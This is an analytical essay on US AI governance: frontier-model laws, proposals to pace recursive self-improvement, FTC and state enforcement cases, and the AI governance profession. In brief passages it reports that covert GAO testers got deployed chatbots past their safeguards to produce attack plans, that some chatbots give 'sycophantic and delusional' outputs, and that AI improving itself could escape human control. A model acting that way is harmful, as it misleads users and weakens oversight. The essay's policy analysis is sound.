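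Zweifel-Keegan returned to the subject in a column apparently from autumn 2026, asking in its title what "all these AI auditors" will be auditing. The question is becoming urgent in Illinois, where large frontier developers must undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law relies on a profession "that does not exist". In a response to a government consultation, IAPP (2023), which sells professional credentials, called them and other independent signs of quality an "essential foundation" for trustworthy AI governance.

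### Models as artifacts

The 2023 executive order also placed duties on companies that built a "dual-use foundation model". To meet that definition, a model had to:

- learn from broad data, generally without human labelling;
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- work across a wide range of contexts;
- perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it could.

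One of the order's examples was a model that made it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that could give such help met the definition even if safeguards blocked that help in the public version.

Companies had to tell the government when they were developing such a model or intended to. Zweifel-Keegan read the order as also requiring red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. He thought the definition probably excluded every model then in existence. Some models were already large enough to qualify, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so the danger test would have been the main reason for their exclusion. A company can't know how dangerous a model is before building and testing it, so the order's reporting rules used a temporary threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, which companies could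 calculate in advance.

State legislators also used computing power to decide which models to cover. Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "light-touch" law that relies on transparency and requires large developers to publish safety plans. Legislators had weakened the bill before Newsom signed it. According to a later Assembly analysis (2025), they removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, excluded models below the computing threshold, and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million.

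New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law are similar to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws by their shared focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ in details such as deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York will give them 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers.

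On 4 December 2026 Zweifel-Keegan argued that these laws, like the strictest tier of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, treat a model as an "artifact", meaning something that a developer can package neatly and a reviewer can inspect at set points in its development. That description fits the computing thresholds and pre-release tests better than it fits other parts of the laws. SB 53, for example, protects whistleblowers, requires incident reports after release, and makes large developers send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. He also called the New York and Illinois laws "copycat laws", which understates how much the Illinois law adds, since its yearly audits go beyond anything in SB 53.

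### Why one review may not be enough

Zweifel-Keegan's December column gives several reasons to doubt rules that depend on a review before release. One is that computing power is a poor guide to capability, so a size threshold can miss a dangerous model. On this point he links to a post by the policy writer Dean Ball, who also criticizes use-based rules. In Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Ball calls such assessments "perhaps the worst possible way" to regulate AI.

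His next reason is the pace of research. He quotes a warning from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI systems, that public evidence cannot rule out "drastic" acceleration in the next couple of years. By "drastic", METR means progress so fast that people can no longer understand and respond to catastrophic risks from new systems. METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, supports the concern. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual auditor, as in Illinois, would find very different systems at each visit.

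He also cites covert tests by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress. In spring 2026, its staff prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained "verified, feasible attacks" that could harm national security and the economy. The results show that safeguards failed in products already on sale. That is a good reason to test models again after release, but a much weaker reason to limit how fast companies develop them.

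The best reason to examine more than a model's release is recursive self-improvement. A company can use a new model to develop its successor long before the public sees either, so a regulator who waits for the release would act only after the activity that caused the concern.

### The governance ladder

Zweifel-Keegan sees the new proposals settling into a "governance ladder", with a different overseer at each level. He starts with disclosure of automated research and development. The RSI Safety Act, a House bill by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a Commerce Department office to receive quarterly reports from developers. Developers would describe how much of their research is done by AI and how much people oversee it. A material change would trigger a further report.

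California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, goes further on disclosure by recommending that developers also report the share of computing power that automated research uses. It gives the state's newly regulated AI auditors a role. Zweifel-Keegan attributes the report to Governor Newsom's four outside experts, but according to the governor, the state's Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with them and the emergency services office.

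The report also recommends giving the state powers well beyond requiring disclosure. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Such a cap would give the state far more control over research than SB 53 does. Newsom had asked the experts to study shutdowns in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), that order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024.

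Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made similar proposals on 30 November in the second of two essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Zweifel-Keegan lists risk assessments during training and internal use, testing by the government or licensed bodies with the power to block a model, evaluators inside companies, and a "speed limit". He describes the limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei's version is narrower because it applies only to a model much stronger than the last, and he opposes a general pause. At the pace METR measured, the wait would last about half to four-fifths of one doubling.

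### Objections to pacing

Zweifel-Keegan calls recursive self-improvement "a loosely defined concept". The California governor's office describes it as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) sets three conditions: the system makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence, each round of changes makes it better at the next, and people exercise little control over the loop. Others use the term for any AI that speeds up AI research.

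The choice of definition decides which companies a rule would cover. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* reports that OpenAI said its GPT-5.3-Codex model helped to engineer itself, because staff used early versions to improve its training. That already meets a loose definition but fails California's test, because people were still involved. A law with the loose definition would cover ordinary programming work at every large developer, while one with the strict definition might not apply until people had already lost control of the process. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that observers disagree about whether today's AI-assisted research is the start of a self-improvement loop.

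Rules can partly avoid this problem by measuring something simpler, such as the share of research that AI performs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests naming the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A developer that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff into applications or safety research. These thresholds would be more precise than a general limit on the speed of development, but someone would still have to choose them.

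Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical of the evidence as well as the concept. He discusses an earlier METR report, dated 5 November, on Anthropic's progress. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously had in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. The estimate may still be right, but outsiders can't check it. This is also a good argument for mandatory disclosure to a regulator, who could see what a company withholds from competitors.

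Amodei's November plan also drew a political objection. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He has a point about licensing and testing, which cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. His objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would bind the companies with the strongest models first. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and xAI had backed Amodei's September call to slow down.

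Even supporters doubt that anyone can yet enforce a common pace. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* quotes a letter in which some 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it. They also said that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposed for the industry. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

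## Enforcement under existing law and the work of governance professionals

None of the federal proposals to pace AI development is law. Zweifel-Keegan has reminded readers since 2023 that companies using personal data or AI must still obey older statutes on credit reports, deceptive advertising, discrimination and privacy. He argues that organisations will need people and processes to govern AI whichever new rules pass. That argument depends partly on existing law, because staff who govern AI have more influence when they can point to a legal duty.

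### People-search firms and General Motors

In September 2023 Zweifel-Keegan noted an FTC settlement with a group of people-search companies, including Instant Checkmate and TruthFinder. He thought the case should worry companies that had tried to avoid the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates background checks. "If it looks like a credit report, it must follow credit report rules," he wrote.

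His fullest example concerns driver data rather than AI. In October 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $220 million to settle with the attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the states' allegations in *The one-two punch is a knockout for driver privacy*. In 2015 GM launched OnStar Smart Driver, which recorded hard braking, acceleration and seat-belt use. By 2018 it also logged a car's location every three seconds while the ignition was on. GM shared driving data with Verisk and LexisNexis, which turned it into risk scores for insurers. Dealership staff earned incentive payments for enrolling buyers and hurried them through the consent screens. A fault kept more than 370,000 drivers enrolled when they appeared not to be. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that GM sold data on nearly 10.3 million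 drivers.

Zweifel-Keegan uses "one-two punch" to describe states' combined use of general consumer protection law and privacy law. Consumer protection law forbids deception, and Oregon's attorney general said GM had promised not to share data with insurers without permission. Privacy law sets duties on matters such as consent and deletion, which a company can violate without breaking a promise. Only 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws in May 2025, so many of the 36 states in the GM settlement probably relied on consumer protection law alone. The settlement itself looks more like privacy law, since GM must now get drivers' clear permission before it collects or shares their driving and location data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026).

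California had settled separately with GM for $12.75 million. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts that settlement's focus on the state's privacy act with the broader consumer protection terms elsewhere. But Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement with GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026) reports that California also accused GM of breaking its Unfair Competition Law, so California too used both privacy and consumer protection law.

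The FTC finished its case first, in January 2026. It barred GM from selling driver data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, but it had no power to fine the company for a first violation of this type. GM's payments to the states now total more than $220 million, over 11 times the $20 million it allegedly made, but only about $21 per driver. Existing law applied throughout the nine years GM ran the programme, but it did little for drivers who didn't know the company was selling their data. No enforcer took public action until 2024, the year The New York Times exposed the programme.

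### Cases about AI products

Four cases give a better idea of whether the claim carries over to AI.

| Case | Enforcer and year | Subject of the complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | FTC, 2023 | Facial recognition that wrongly matched customers to suspected shoplifters | Five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of the technology |
| Pieces Technologies | Texas, 2024 | Accuracy figures in advertising for a hospital AI tool | Settlement without a financial penalty |
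| Rytr | FTC, 2024 | An AI writing tool that other people could use for fraud | FTC set its order aside in December 2025 |
| Cox Media Group | FTC, 2026 | A supposed AI service for listening to conversations | $930,000, shared with two marketing firms, and a 20-year order |

Only the Rite Aid case is mainly about how a working AI system treated people. Zweifel-Keegan analysed it outside the column, in *Biased AI systems face the music*, written for IAPP members. The FTC alleged that the drugstore chain had loaded low-quality photographs into the system and sent staff match alerts without showing how likely each match was to be correct. Thousands of false matches followed, and staff searched some customers and accused others of crimes in front of their families. The FTC found that women and Black, Asian and Latino customers were especially likely to be harmed. The agency did not need an AI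 statute to bring the case. If Rite Aid uses such a system again after the ban, it must assess the risks in writing, test the system at least once a year, train its operators and answer complaints within 30 days.

Zweifel-Keegan predicted that this would "likely be the first of many AI bias enforcements from the FTC". So far he has been wrong. Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (April 2026) described the agency's AI work as a matter of advertising law rather than bias or discrimination.

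He also expected people to look back on Rite Aid as the start of a "common law of AI governance". Common law normally means law that judges build up case by case. Privacy lawyers use the phrase more loosely for FTC settlements, which bind only the company involved but help other companies learn what the agency expects. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) found that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. Without court rulings, the guidance from these settlements can change when the agency's priorities change.

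The FTC's settlement with Rytr is an example. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". That week, in IAPP's *Can consumer protection enforcement unduly burden AI innovation*, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that the settlement "could be ripe for re-examination" because both Republican commissioners had dissented from it. Five months later the FTC concluded that its complaint did not meet the legal requirements of the FTC Act and set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the agency's first action to implement the plan.

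The Cox settlement, announced on 21 May 2026 according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), is almost the reverse of Rite Aid. Cox and its partners told advertisers that their AI could identify likely customers by listening through phones and smart speakers. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A two-sided market of AI deception* that the FTC would probably have treated real eavesdropping without consent as an unfair practice. But the FTC alleged that the companies were just reselling email marketing lists at a mark-up, and it treated the small businesses that bought the service as the deceived consumers. The case confirms that existing law covers false claims about AI, but it provides little guidance on how that law would govern an AI system, because none was involved.

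In the same column he listed other forms of AI deception and suggested that some might not yet have led to enforcement. One was advertising unvalidated performance. Texas had already brought a similar case. McDonald Hopkins' *Texas AG arrives at first of its kind settlement regarding AI use* explains that the state objected to accuracy metrics that Pieces had developed itself and used in its advertising, calling them "likely inaccurate".

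Existing law applies to AI most easily in cases of false advertising, because an enforcer can compare the claim with the product without deciding how an AI system ought to behave. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, finds that scrutiny of misleading AI claims has increased since the FTC began its campaign in September 2024.

State attorneys general say their powers go much further. Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Connecticut's attorney general applied the state's civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust laws to AI. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) concludes that state attorneys general now lead AI enforcement, ahead of federal regulators. The GM settlement makes such claims more credible, but a memorandum is still an enforcer's own view of its powers.

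### Chatbots and the limits of old law

Existing law is harder to apply to chatbots. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general warned companies that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs may break consumer protection and children's privacy laws. But flattery is not obviously a false claim about a product, so a state might have to argue that the design itself is unfair.

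Many legislators have preferred to write new rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *As chatbots go mainstream, new laws proliferate*, describes a Washington State law, in force from January 2027, that restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, including imitating a romantic partner. Individuals can sue under it, so enforcement won't depend only on the attorney general. He warns that its broad definition of a companion chatbot could also cover a customer service bot built to keep up a relationship with the customer.

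*We need to talk about chatbot privacy* describes a different difficulty for privacy law. A language model retains nothing from a conversation once it has produced its answer. The app around it simulates memory by storing past exchanges as vector embeddings, numerical summaries that it can search for relevant facts to feed back to the model. The app may also log steps that the user never sees. Personal information can therefore end up in parts of the system where it is hard to delete. The FTC could order GM to delete its driver data, including data derived by algorithm, but with a chatbot, regulators would first have to settle what counts as the user's data. Zweifel-Keegan noted that a rule covering only "inputs" and "outputs" might miss some of the risk.

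Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had anticipated the general problem. In EPIC's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023), he praised the FTC for outpacing Congress but said it could "only take it case by case" and that legislation was needed. By 2026 the FTC had made the case-by-case approach its policy. *FTC Commissioner Meador stresses agency preference for 'case-by-case' enforcement* (Duball, 2026) reports that the agency has no plans for prescriptive rules on digital issues.

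### A profession to govern AI

IAPP opened its AI Governance Center in May 2023, with privacy executives from Microsoft, IBM and Google as advisers. IAPP's president, J. Trevor Hughes, told Tech Brew (2023) that risk frameworks and an AI bill of rights would mean nothing without people inside organisations. That November, Zweifel-Keegan predicted in his IAPP column that the next few years would build the foundation of the AI governance profession "in a way that will define the field for decades". He reasoned that once the federal government adopted a set of practices for its own AI, other organisations would come to expect them too.

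Two years later, in his November 2025 IAPP column on the White House's draft order against state AI laws, he made the more modest claim that operational governance is part of "almost any approach to AI policy", even a deregulatory one. The draft's main goal for AI was truth, but making a model truthful requires someone to decide what to measure, test the system and keep checking it after release, much as they would for fairness or safety.

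A profession appears to be forming. About 200 people took a three-hour exam in Washington in April 2024, according to Swift (2024) in *IAPP's new AI thought leader says human element needed for system governance*. The infographic for IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) states that 77% of organisations are working on AI governance, as are more than 85% of those that use AI. "Working on" could describe anything from a full department to a draft policy.

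IAPP also has a commercial interest in the answer. On the page for its *AI Governance Center*, it describes a "rapidly growing need" for qualified professionals and offers to train and certify them. It produced the survey with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The figures may still be accurate, but this is a good reason to look for evidence from bodies that do not sell courses. Federal agencies, for example, kept most of their AI governance duties when the president changed, and the GM settlement, whose terms last 20 years, requires executive sign-off and independent assessments. IAPP's commercial interest does not explain why enforcers keep writing such duties into their orders. The duties show demand for the work, though not necessarily for certificates.

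The prediction about "decades" can't be judged yet, but the practices are still changing. Perkins Coie's *AI Governance* (2026), on that year's IAPP summit, reports a panel's warning that a live system may soon differ from the one a company's lawyers reviewed, and that documentation can go out of date within months. The panel recommended tracking model versions and deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new assessment. This supports the 2025 claim, since continuous monitoring takes more staff time than a single review. It counts somewhat against the 2023 claim, because a foundation that professionals are still rebuilding may not define the field for long. The 2025 claim is also much harder to get wrong, because almost any company with an AI system needs someone to look after it, and the claim leaves open how much authority that person should have.

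### Hartzog's challenge

The best objection to relying on governance staff appeared in the column seven weeks before the forecast. In September 2023 Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside executives from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Zweifel-Keegan reported that Hartzog called ethical principles and transparency "half-measures" unless legal protections backed them. Hartzog wanted firm duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality because companies know far more about their AI systems than the people affected by them. He agreed with part of the column's first claim, since he also wanted stronger enforcement of existing consumer protection law.

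Hartzog also made a criticism that is more awkward for the profession, that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask "whether particular AI systems should exist at all". Even a perfectly unbiased system can help someone manipulate or dominate other people. An impact assessment may find that a hiring program treats every group equally without addressing whether an employer should be scoring applicants' faces.

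Zweifel-Keegan singled out the testimony for praise but did not answer it, turning instead to the poor prospects for legislation that year. He came closest to a reply when he suggested that existing law might reach harmful design, for example by treating a developer as having supplied the means for someone else's deception. The FTC tried a very similar approach in the Rytr case, which it has since abandoned. In the agency's statement, its consumer protection director said that the mere possibility of misuse is not a lawful reason to condemn a product.

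The Rite Aid case shows that existing law can sometimes stop a company from using a system, but only after the harm has occurred and for that company alone. New legislation can go further. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led Hartzog's hearing, have since proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban chatbot companions for minors. The late 2026 proposals to slow AI development also come closer to Hartzog's question, although they mostly concern when a company may build a system rather than whether it should.

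IAPP's interest deserves the most attention here. The column openly discusses problems with AI, and IAPP's policy neutrality allows for Hartzog's view. But IAPP's members make AI systems acceptable to use, so the association has less reason to dwell on systems that nobody should use. Governance staff can advise an employer to drop a product, but they usually can't force it to.
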